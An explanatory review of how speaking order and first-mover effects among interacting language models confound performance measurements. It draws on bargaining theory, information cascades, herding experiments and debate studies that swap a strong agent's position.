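# Turn order and first-mover effects among interacting language models, and how they distort measured performance

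## What turn order is and how it can distort a measurement

A large language model is a program that reads a text and writes a continuation of it. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a goal, instructions and some way to act, and they often put several agents on one task. The agents may debate a question before a vote, negotiate a price on behalf of two companies, or play a game against each other. Turn order is the sequence in which the agents speak or act, and an agent's place in that sequence is its seat. A first-mover effect is any gain or loss in an agent's results that comes from going first rather than later.

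Turn order matters most when researchers want to measure a model's lasting traits. A researcher who lets two models bargain a thousand times usually wants to know which one bargains better, which one is honest and which one caves in. If one model gets the better place in the turn order more often, its score reflects both its traits and that advantage, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 papers on debates between models and concluded that agent order is "rarely controlled as an experimental variable".

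### How the first turn reaches everyone else

The software that runs a discussion keeps the transcript. On each agent's turn, it pastes what the others have said so far into that agent's input, and the model writes its turn from that input. Of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 86.1% pass messages on word for word, so the first turn usually appears unedited in the input of every agent that speaks after it.

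In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates with three agents and four rounds, for a total of twelve statements. Only the first statement is independent of the other agents. Even the first speaker's second statement responds to the other agents' replies to its first.

A turn order effect differs from a context position effect, in which a model's judgement changes because of where a text stands in its input, with the texts themselves unchanged. Changing who speaks first also changes what the models write. The two effects can favour opposite positions. Xu and colleagues found an advantage for the first speaker, but they cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which independently written statements carried more weight when they came later in the input.

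### Three protocols

The protocol, or the rules for who speaks when and who sees what, determines how soon the other agents see the first turn. In a sequential protocol, the agents speak one after another, and each sees what was said before its turn. In a simultaneous protocol, the agents write their statements for a round without seeing one another's statements from that round.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested sequential and simultaneous turns on the same 1,000 everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum whose readers judge who behaved badly. In the sequential version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might rule first, and GPT-4.1 would read its verdict and reasons before ruling. In the simultaneous version, both models ruled without seeing the other's answer. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and ruled again, for up to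 four rounds.

Names for turn orders vary from paper to paper. *ChatEval* (2023), which describes a system where several agents jointly grade a text, uses "one-by-one" and "simultaneous-talk". *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) distinguishes designs by whether an agent can see messages from the current round while it writes, which is what to look for in any design. Among the designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues, 42.4% are sequential, 47.0% are simultaneous, and 8.0% alternate between the two.

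According to *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025), simultaneous-talk is meant "to nullify the impact of the speaking order", but it can do that only within a round. From the second round on, the agents read each other's statements, which the software has to paste in some order, so a context position effect can return. In the *ChatEval* tests with ChatGPT, one-by-one discussion also worked better than simultaneous discussion. Letting later speakers build on earlier ones is often the reason for holding a discussion, and simultaneous-talk prevents this within a round.

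In an asynchronous protocol, agents act whenever they are ready instead of taking turns, so faster models act earlier and more often. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put an agent built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B into a group chat where people were playing Mafia, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to avoid being voted out. The software repeatedly prompted the model to choose between posting and waiting, and made a second call to write the message only if the model chose to post. Other players could post in the meantime, and the agent's message would not take their posts into account.

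When a game doesn't wait for slow models, a fast model can seem more skilled than it is, and a slow one less. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a shooting game that either waits for every model to decide or advances every 40 milliseconds regardless. The median reply took 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about eighty of those steps, and 65 milliseconds for the small model Gemma-4 E4B. In the last-survivor matches, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.54 when the game waited to 0.33 when it didn't, and Gemini fell from 0.82 to 0.54. Qwen-3.5 9B, another small and fast model, rose from 0.09 to 0.12.

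Qwen's rise does not show that it is good at real-time play. In a companion tournament, a program that chose its actions at random also rose, from 0.09 to 0.12, presumably because its opponents had got worse. Rivals acting first explis only part of why the slow models fell. Gemini dropped from 0.93 to 0.16 when it played alone, because a shot aimed three seconds ago tends to miss. *GPTNT* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison in a bomb-defusal game, with a clock that either runs or pauses while the models write.

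### Where an order effect comes from

If the first speaker comes out ahead, the cause may be the rules of the game, a difference in what the speakers know, or a quirk of the model.

The rules of a negotiation can create a turn-order effect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and their profits shrank as the talks went on. Whoever is proposing can ask for a little extra, because refusing delays the deal and reduces the other side's profit. Two perfectly rational players would show the same effect, and bargaining theory predicts its size.

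Information, by contrast, often puts the opener at a disadvantage because later speakers know more. They can copy a good answer, repair a bad one, or keep quiet about something that an earlier speaker gave away. In Liang and Xu's game, only the buyer knows the state of demand, so a buyer who opens gives the seller a clue that waiting would have kept private for one more turn. An agent that adopts a better argument from an earlier speaker isn't showing a weakness.

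The remaining factor is the model's own sensitivity to position, names and anchors. Anchoring is the pull of an early number or claim on later judgements. This sensitivity is easiest to look for in a game where nobody moves first. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Both faced the same payoffs and saw the same record of past rounds. Yet the player labelled "Agent 1" leaned towards defecting every time, while "Agent 2" cooperated more or reacted to what the other had done.

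Rules and information can't explain that. Huynh and colleagues speculate that models take the first-mentioned name as a cue for higher status, but the label and the place in the prompt changed together, so either could be the cause. The result also needs some caution because it comes from an appendix that disagrees with the main text about which language has the most unconditional defection. The appendix names English and the main text names Arabic. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large) are also old.

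The causes are usually mixed. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study of debates over Reddit disputes, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round in 66.1% of cases when neither could see the other's verdict. When they took turns, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round if Claude went first, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. Perhaps GPT-4.1 agreed more often when it went second because Claude's reasons were convincing, which would be a legitimate use of information.

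But in the simultaneous version, GPT-4.1 also read Claude's reasons, one round later, and it changed its verdict in only 3.1% of all cases, or about one in eleven of the cases where the two had disagreed. Reading Claude's verdict beforehand removed about seven in ten of the disagreements. The difference seems to depend on whether GPT-4.1 had already given a verdict, and that looks much more like a quirk than like learning.

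GPT-4.1 would have looked stubborn to a researcher who ran only the simultaneous version and conformist to one who ran only the sequential version. The 40% is odd because Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than when ruling without seeing it, yet Sachdeva and van Nuenen's statistical model gives Claude almost no reaction to verdicts from the same round. They ran each debate once, on models without step-by-step reasoning, so newer models may well behave differently.

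### The first turn sets a frame

The opening message in a negotiation can greatly affect the result, as an invented case illustrates. A landlord's agent and a tenant's agent have to settle a deposit of $1,000. Both know from the same file that the carpet is nine years old and stained, that a new one costs $800, and that a thorough cleaning costs between $100 and $250. Neither side loses anything by waiting.

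In one hypothetical negotiation, the landlord's agent goes first and writes that the carpet is ruined, a new one costs 800 dollars, and the tenant should pay for it. The tenant's agent answers that the carpet was old and offers 300. The landlord's agent comes down to 600, the tenant's agent offers 450, and they settle on that amount.

This time the tenant's agent opens. It writes that a nine-year-old carpet has no value left, so only the cleaning is in dispute, and it offers $100. The landlord's agent replies that proper cleaning costs $250. The tenant's agent offers $150, the landlord's agent counters with $200, and they settle there.

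The side that spoke first decided whether the dispute was about a replacement or a cleaning, which options were considered, and which number the negotiation started from. The other side disputed only the number. Since the file and the rules were the same both times, the 250-dollar difference between the two settlements would count as a quirk if real models behaved this way.

There are signs that language models sometimes anchor on what the first speaker says. In the meeting-scheduling task of *CalBench* (2026), the first speaker often anchors the discussion by proposing or ruling out time slots before it has seen how much the others will reveal. In the simulated camera sales of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer named the first figure than when the seller did. This is consistent with anchoring, but a first offer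 can also carry information or be worth more under the rules, and we can't separate these explanations using an average price. Xu and colleagues point to similar research on human teams, where a junior member who speaks first can anchor the discussion in a way that senior colleagues never fully correct.

### Turn order as a confound

A confound is a factor that varies with the one under study, so a researcher can mistake its effect for that of the studied factor. Turn order becomes a confound when agents with some trait have a particular position in the order more often than other agents do.

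Imagine a two-player game in which the first speaker wins 60% of the time, whatever its character. An honest agent plays a dishonest one, and for some dull reason, say the order of names in a configuration file, the honest agent goes first in 75% of the games. Its expected win rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.55.$$

The dishonest rival wins the other 45%. Honesty appears to be worth ten points, and it is worth nothing. Over 1,000 games the expected wins look like this:

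| Seat | Honest agent | Dishonest rival |
|---|---|---|
| First | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Second | 100 of 250 (40%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| Both seats | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

The two agents do equally well when they hold the same seat. The gap between them appears only in the bottom row, which is the row a leaderboard would show.

Playing more games doesn't remove the effect of the seat. If the two agents were evenly matched and shared the seats evenly, a split at least as lopsided as 550 to 450 would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the difference would pass a routine significance test. It would also recur in another thousand games with the same seating, but the test can't show that the seat caused it.

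The general case is short. Write $p$ for the first speaker's win rate and $q$ for the share of games in which the honest agent goes first. If honesty itself does nothing, the gap between the two agents is

$$(2q - 1)(2p - 1).$$

Here the gap is 0.5 × 0.2, or ten points. It disappears if the seat doesn't matter ($p$ = 0.5) or if both agents go first equally often ($q$ = 0.5). Most of the remedies rely on choosing $q$, because an experimenter can nearly always set it but can rarely set $p$.

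A confound can also hide a real effect. Suppose honesty does help, so that the honest agent wins 65% of its games from the first seat and 45% from the second, against 55% and 35% for its rival. If the honest agent goes first in only a quarter of the games, it wins 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.45, or exactly half, so the total doesn't show its ten-point advantage in each seat.

All this assumes that agents don't choose when they speak. In an asynchronous protocol they partly do, so an agent's traits may affect its place in the order. A candid agent might speak early because it has nothing to hide. If speaking early wins games, its honesty helped it win by changing the order, and it would be wrong to call the order a confound. The records alone often can't show which caused which. In the Mafia games of Eckhaus and colleagues, the players who posted the most messages were the most likely to lose the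 vote. Talking a lot may draw suspicion, or players already under suspicion may talk more to defend themselves.

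## What theory predicts about going first

Researchers who compare results by seat need to know what the results would look like if the models had no quirks. The rules alone can favour one seat, so equal results may need as much explanation as unequal ones.

### Haggling over a shrinking pie

In the standard model of bargaining, from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1 until one accepts the other's proposal. After each refusal, the pie is worth a fraction δ of its previous value, so with δ = 0.9 a pie of $100 is worth $90 a round later.

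Call the proposer's share $x$. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and can get $x$ herself, but only a round later, when it is worth $\delta x$ in today's money. She will therefore accept $\delta x$ now and refuse anything less. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest:

$$x = 1 - \delta x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the players agree on the first offer, which gives the opener 52.6% and the responder 47.4%. The responder gets less because she would have to wait for her turn to make a counteroffer.

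This result assumes that nobody believes an empty threat. The responder could announce that she will refuse anything under 60%, but if she is then offered 50%, refusing would leave her with 47.4% at best. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows that any split can be an equilibrium if such threats are allowed. A language model that believes them could do far worse than the formula predicts, whether it is the proposer or the responder.

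Players may also differ in patience. If the opener's fraction is $\delta_1$ and the responder's is $\delta_2$, the opener gets

$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

If a patient player has a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one has 0.8, the patient player gets 71.4% when she goes first and 64.3% when she goes second. Going first adds about seven percentage points to either player's share, but the difference in patience has a much larger effect. A study in which each player went first equally often would find that the patient player averaged 67.9% and the impatient one 32.1%, and that gap would come from the difference in patience.

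The advantage of making the first offer shrinks as the time between offers gets shorter, because rejecting an offer then causes less delay. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that the advantage disappears as that time approaches zero, though the more patient player still gets more. If both players are equally patient, the split approaches half and half.

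A deadline has a much larger effect. Binmore and colleagues credit the economist Ingolf Ståhl with solving such games by working backwards from the last round. If the rules allow only one offer, the responder's alternative is nothing, so the opener can keep practically everything. If they allow two, the responder makes the last offer and could take the whole pie when it is worth 0.9, so the opener has to give her 90% straight away. The same reasoning gives the opener's share for any limit, here with δ = 0.9 and no payoff without a deal:

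| Offers allowed | Opener's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 10 | 34% |
| No limit | 52.6% |

Simulated negotiations need some limit on the number of rounds. If the models know the limit, theory predicts that going first is an advantage when the opener also makes the last offer. Changing the limit from nine rounds to ten gives the last offer to the other side, which moves the opener's predicted share from well above half to well below.

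The split also depends on the form of the waiting cost. Rubinstein considered players who each pay a fixed fee per round. If the opener pays 2 cents a round and the responder 3, the opener gets the whole dollar. If the fees are swapped, the opener gets 2 cents. Going first is worth 2 cents here, and the one-cent difference in fees determines almost all of the split. Binmore and colleagues note that when the fees are equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the players refuse offers before they agree.

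The responder may also be able to walk away to another deal. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an outside offer worth 40% of the pie does not change the responder's share, which is already 47.4%. An outside offer worth 60% leaves the opener with only 40%, despite going first.

With more than two players, the result depends on who proposes after a refusal. Ray analyzes equally patient players who ignore the history of the talks. With three such players and δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 35.7% if whoever refuses first makes the next proposal, and 40% if a lottery picks the next proposer. Other equilibria exist if players respond to the history, so the baseline is less certain than with two players.

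The prediction also becomes less firm when players lose almost nothing by waiting. If two players can split a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, but a simulated negotiation comes close to this case when offers are in whole dollars and the instructions set no penalty for delay. The invented dispute over the carpet is also close to it, and there the model gives no reason why opening should have been worth anything.

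Equal shares are the right baseline under some rules. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, talks can break down when the players are tough. The player with the bigger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. As a result, each player ends up with half.

All these figures assume highly rational players with equal bargaining skill. If the theory predicts a split of 52.6 to 47.4 and two language models split the pie 60 to 40 in the opener's favor, the rules account for 2.6 of the opener's ten points above half. The other 7.4 could come from anchoring, poor reasoning or caring about something other than money, and the theory provides no way to distinguish these causes.

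### Committing first and seeing first

Going first can also help because it forces the other player to adapt. The textbook case is the Stackelberg game. *Game Theory* (Loiseau, 2016) introduces it with two firms, such as Coke and Pepsi, that sell the same product at a price that falls as they produce more.

Suppose production is free for two firms and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns $16. If one firm chooses first and can't change its choice, it makes 6 units. The other firm then does best by making 3, so the price is $3, and the firms earn $18 and $9. The second firm earns $7 less than it would with simultaneous choices, even though it knows what the first firm chose.

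The leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would do better making 4.5 units than 6, and a follower who expected that would have made more than 3. In a chat between language models, an announcement that one firm will make 6 units is not binding unless the software enforces it. If the second model still settles on 3 units, it is relying on a promise that the first model has a reason to break.

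Matching pennies favours the second mover. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. With simultaneous moves and random choices, each wins half the time. If the second player sees the first coin before choosing, they win every game. The first speaker's win rate, $p$, is then 0, and a model that loses every game it opens has made no mistake.

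### How the first few answers can decide the rest

Early movers also matter when everyone in a group wants the same thing, such as the right answer. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how rational people can make a mistake by copying one another. An information cascade begins when earlier choices outweigh agents' own evidence, so that their choices no longer depend on it.

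Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be A or B. Each agent gets a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and then announces A or B. The others hear the announcement but never see the clue. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

1. Agent 1 has only its own clue and announces what the clue suggests.
2. Agent 2 repeats agent 1's answer if its own clue agrees. If the clue disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and agent 2 flips a coin.
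3. If the first two both announced A, agent 3 should announce A even when its own clue points to B. Agent 1 certainly had an A clue and agent 2 probably did, so the odds still favour A by about 1.3 to 1.
4. Agent 4 learns nothing from agent 3, who would have announced A either way. It therefore faces the same choice and makes it in the same way, as does everyone after it.

If the first two disagree, agent 2's clue must have contradicted agent 1's. The two clues cancel out, so agent 3 chooses as if it were agent 1.

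Now say that A is right. The chances that the first two agents both announce the right answer, or both the wrong one, are

$$0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.595, \qquad 0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.195.$$

In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the process restarts with the next two. The share of sequences that end up locked onto the wrong answer is therefore

$$\frac{0.195}{0.595 + 0.195} \approx 0.247,$$

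or about one in four. An agent acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the whole group does little better than one member.

A majority vote on the same clues is far more accurate than answering in sequence. If the agents write down what their clues suggest before hearing anyone else, a majority vote of 11 agents is wrong 7.8% of the time, and a vote of 25 less than 2%. A sequence of 25 agents is still wrong about a quarter of the time, because agents after the second usually ignore their own clues.

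Agent 1 has great influence in this model, though it has no special skill. The group locks onto the wrong answer in 4% of cases when agent 1's clue is right and in 74% when it is wrong. Overall, the group ends up with agent 1's answer about 90% of the time, whereas a majority vote of 25 agents would match it about 70% of the time. A researcher who saw the 90% figure might conclude that the agents defer too much to the first speaker, even though every agent reasoned correctly from what it could see.

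The numbers depend on details that experiments seldom fix. If agents follow their own clue when the evidence is balanced, instead of flipping a coin, wrong cascades fall from 25% to 16%. Cascades are also fragile. After two announcements of A, publishing a single clue for B is enough to make the next agent with a B clue announce B. This fragility matters for language models in a discussion because they usually give reasons with their answers, and a reason can reveal the clue behind an answer. However, an agent that merely copied an answer may also give a fluent reason.

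### The herding theorem

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, applied this theory to language models. In each agent, a language model reads a private text and reduces it to a simple label, such as whether the text contains hate speech. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities based on that label and earlier agents' actions, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Later agents see the action but neither the text nor the label.

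Their theorem states that, with probability 1, such a sequence will herd after a finite number of agents, meaning that every later agent takes the same action. This happens because a label from a short list can shift the probabilities only by a limited amount. With two possible states and a language model that labels 80% of texts correctly in each, for example, one contrary label can't overturn a shared belief of 80% or more. Once the belief has passed that point, the actions carry no new information, so the belief stops changing even if it is wrong.

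The result depends on several assumptions. The state of the world stays fixed, and there are finitely many states, labels and actions. Agents know how reliable the labels are and apply Bayes' rule exactly. Each agent's private evidence is either hidden from the others or visible to only a limited number of the agents that follow. In the latter case, agents also ignore the actions of those whose evidence they can see. If all evidence stayed visible permanently, the labels would accumulate and normally reveal the truth.

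A corollary extends the herding result to chains in which only the first agent gets fresh evidence and each later agent reads a text written by the one before it. Jain and Krishnamurthy describe a different problem for agents that act without a fixed order. An agent can update on a shared belief that already includes its own earlier evidence. It then counts that evidence twice, which gives agents that report early more weight than their evidence deserves.

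As an illustration, they used the open model Mixtral-8x7B to identify accounts that spread hate speech. Both runs they show ended in a cascade, one of them on the wrong answer. The figure and the text label the two states in opposite ways, so it is unclear whether the agents in that run cleared an account that spread hate speech or flagged one that didn't. Two runs are also too few to show how often wrong cascades happen.

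The larger limitation is that the Bayesian program makes the decisions. It would herd with labels from any equally noisy source, so the theorem doesn't establish that language models herd when they decide for themselves. Jain and Krishnamurthy argue that a language model's own choices can look like those of a Bayesian agent with limited attention. They fitted a model of such an agent to 200 hate-speech ratings from a LLaMA-based agent, but that agent worked alone and had no predecessors to copy.

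### What 168,480 agents did

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had language models make the decisions in an adaptation of Music Lab. In that 2006 experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts gave people 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. In some markets people could see how often others had downloaded each song, and the hit could differ from one of these markets to the next.

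For the new version, Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 songs and used only their titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four to read, and recommended any number of those four. It acted once and exchanged no messages with the others.

Every model was tested in three conditions. In the independent condition, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order, with no information about other agents' choices. Under weak influence, agents also saw how many recommendations each title had received so far, but the order was still random. Under strong influence, they saw the same counts, and the most recommended titles appeared at the top. Each influence condition had eight parallel worlds of 720 agents, all starting with zero recommendations.

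Five of the 13 models had step-by-step reasoning: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B.

If counts had no effect, parallel worlds would end up nearly alike. Hashemi and colleagues measured how much a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds. Across the 13 models, the average difference was 0.0239 under strong influence and 0.0028 between random halves of the independent group. About 57% of the recommendations in one strong-influence world would have to move to other songs to match another world, compared with about 7% without influence. The worlds had the same songs, model and instructions, so chance differences in the earlier choices must have grown as later agents responded to them.

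The recommendations also moved away from what the same models chose independently. Hashemi and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of people in the original Music Lab under weak influence, and four times under strong influence. Models without step-by-step reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high.

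To look at early movers directly, they compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each world with those of all later agents. The table sets that correlation beside the one between a song's final share and its share in the independent condition:

| Population | Independent share, weak | First 30, weak | Independent share, strong | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
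| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Reasoning models, mean | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models, mean | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted those of later agents better than the choices of 1,440 independent agents did in all 13 models under strong influence, and in every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. Early and late agents run on the same model and share its preferences, so their choices would correlate somewhat even without influence. But if shared preferences were the only cause, the 1,440 independent agents would be better predictors than the 30 early ones, and they were usually worse.

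People recovered from early accidents more reliably than the models did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history into halves and checked whether the later choices matched the independent ranking more closely than the earlier ones. People's later choices did so in 15 of 16 worlds, and their average correlation with the ranking rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. The models' correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and its average change was close to zero under strong influence. The models might still have recovered in a longer run.

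The comparison with people is rough because the people heard music, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded what they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four songs. That limit matters because a song that nobody picks can't get a recommendation. When agents could pick 12 songs, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, though the differences between worlds shrank much less. Lowering the randomness of the models' output didn't reduce the herding.

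A context position effect could explain part of the strong-influence result, since popular songs were at the top of the list. In the independent condition, though, most models picked about equally from every position, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for the top. Position can't explain the weak-influence result, because each agent saw a new random order. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first as a direct test, but did not run it.

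More capable models generally herded less. The rank correlation between divergence and a general index of model ability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Newer models may therefore herd less on similar tasks, but a correlation across thirteen models can't establish that ability is the cause. Even the models that herded least didn't reliably correct themselves.

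The experiment provides good evidence that early choices can influence a large group of language models, at least when later agents see running totals. It doesn't show that the models were irrational, because a count may be useful evidence of quality, and "best song" here means only what the same model recommends when it can't see the counts. The early agents didn't win anything, so the experiment doesn't show a first-mover advantage in any score.

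The effect of any one position in the order is also unsettled. The first 30 agents had already seen one another's counts, and unlike a first speaker in a debate, none of them gave reasons or got a second turn. Hashemi and colleagues left the early leader to chance. A sharper test would let the researcher choose the leader by starting some worlds with invented counts.

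## Experiments that change the speaking order in a group discussion

Researchers who control the software that runs a discussion can choose which model speaks first. They can run the same debate twice, changing only the speaking order, and compare the results.

### Moving the strong agent from last place to first

Xu and colleagues built debating teams from two weak agents running on the same model and one strong agent running on a model that scored higher when it worked alone. They paired each of five weak models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B) with each of two strong ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash), for ten pairings in total.

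Each team answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AQuA-RAT has algebra problems. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final-round answers decided the team's answer. Every team debated every question twice, once with the strong agent speaking first and once with it speaking last.

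To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also had each model answer every question alone. They counted only the questions on which the two models disagreed and the team chose one of their two answers, which was about 45% of the total. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the team chose the strong model's answer. For example, if the strong model picks B alone and the weak model picks H, the strong agent prevails if the team answers B, and the weak agents prevail if it answers H.

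| Benchmark | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |
| All four | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

In all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first, though the difference ranged from almost nothing to 59 points. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 combinations, lower in eight and equal in two.

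Even 58.83% is a good result for an agent with one vote out of three. Without discussion, the two weak agents would usually give the same answer and win the vote, so the strong agent prevails only if it persuades at least one of them. The discussion also helped the team as a whole, since its accuracy in either order was higher than the 62.32% the strong models averaged alone.

The strong agent's 21-point gain in influence comes with a gain of only 2.3 points in accuracy. Influence is measured on 45% of the questions, so the swap changes whose answer wins on about nine or ten questions in every hundred, and the strong agent is wrong on some of those. The strong models answer about 21 more questions in a hundred correctly than the weak ones do, and that whole lead comes from questions on which they disagree. If these nine or ten questions were typical disagreements, a rough calculation suggests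 that accuracy should have risen by about four points. The smaller rise suggests that the answers the strong agent gave up when it spoke last were less reliable than its usual ones, so some of its deference was probably sensible.

Speaking order mattered more when the models were closer in ability. For every ten points of difference in their solo accuracy, the effect of order on influence shrank by about four points. This is a problem for ranking models, because accurate rankings matter most when models are close in ability.

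### Late or outnumbered?

Xu and colleagues conclude that agents have more influence when they speak first. Their two orders support a narrower claim, which is easiest to see by writing out all twelve turns, with S for the strong agent and W for a weak one:

- Strong first: **S** WWS WWS WWS WW
- Strong last: WWS WWS WWS WW **S**

The two sequences are identical except for the strong agent's turn in bold, which comes at the end of one debate and the start of the other. At the end, that turn can change only the strong agent's own vote, because nobody speaks after it. At the start, the strong agent writes it before hearing anyone, and both weak agents read it. The weak agents can therefore respond to four of the strong agent's statements when it goes first, but only three when it goes last.

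The lost turn at the end probably matters little, since the agents' agreement had mostly levelled off by the fourth round in a pilot on 50 questions. The opening turn looks more important, but before the strong agent first speaks, it also reads two statements that usually agree with each other. The experiment therefore can't show whether speaking late or being outnumbered reduces its influence.

An agent that sees two matching answers can have good reason to adopt that answer, as in the theory of cascades. The agreement is weaker evidence here because the two answers come from copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. The strong agent's instructions don't include the fact that the other agents are copies.

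A debate in the order weak, strong, weak would help separate the effect of not speaking first from the effect of being outnumbered, because the strong agent would hear only one opposing answer before its first turn. If its influence stayed near 80%, the main problem would be hearing two opposing answers first. If its influence fell to about 59%, not speaking first would be enough to explain the result. Xu and colleagues tested neither this order nor debates between only two agents.

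The prompt wording may add to the effect. After the debate's first answer, agents receive a prompt for an "updated answer" that uses the others' reasoning "as additional advice". An agent in the last seat seems to receive this prompt before it has given any answer to update.

Xu and colleagues print one debate about what determines the choice of standard dimensions for keys, the small metal pieces that lock a wheel to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite spoke first and chose the thickness of the key, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose thickness as well. All three kept that answer to the end, and none of them mentioned the diameter. If many debates went this way, the main problem with speaking last would be that the model's own answer never reached the others.

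### Making the late speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then left the strong agent in last place and changed its instructions. They described it as having low agreeableness and told it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. Its influence rose by 9.55 points, to 68.38%, and accuracy rose by 1.64 points, to 68.08%. The new instructions recovered a little under half of the influence and about 70% of the accuracy lost when the agent spoke last.

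In the debate about keys, the less agreeable agent kept the shaft's diameter as its answer and explained why thickness was only a consequence of it. Both weak agents changed their answers in the next round. Telling the strong agent to be more agreeable instead reduced influence by 11.07 points and accuracy by 5.13 points.

Giving the strong agent more influence didn't always improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues also made the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent's influence reached 71.43%, but accuracy fell back to 67.23%. The weak agents are sometimes right, and the team can't benefit from that if they always give in.

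The remedy may depend on how the prompt is worded. Xu and colleagues tried a shorter prompt that only told the agent to assume low agreeableness, on the pairing of GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy was 74.17%, while their results for the same pairing without any personality prompt average about 74.4%. The shorter prompt therefore did not improve accuracy, although influence was still about two points higher. Most of the accuracy gain in the main experiment may have come from the explicit instruction to hold on to an answer.

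Prompts about extraversion are another reason for care, because whichever side received one lost three or four points of influence, whether the prompt asked for high or low extraversion. Perhaps any instruction to act out a personality slightly distracts a model from arguing its case.

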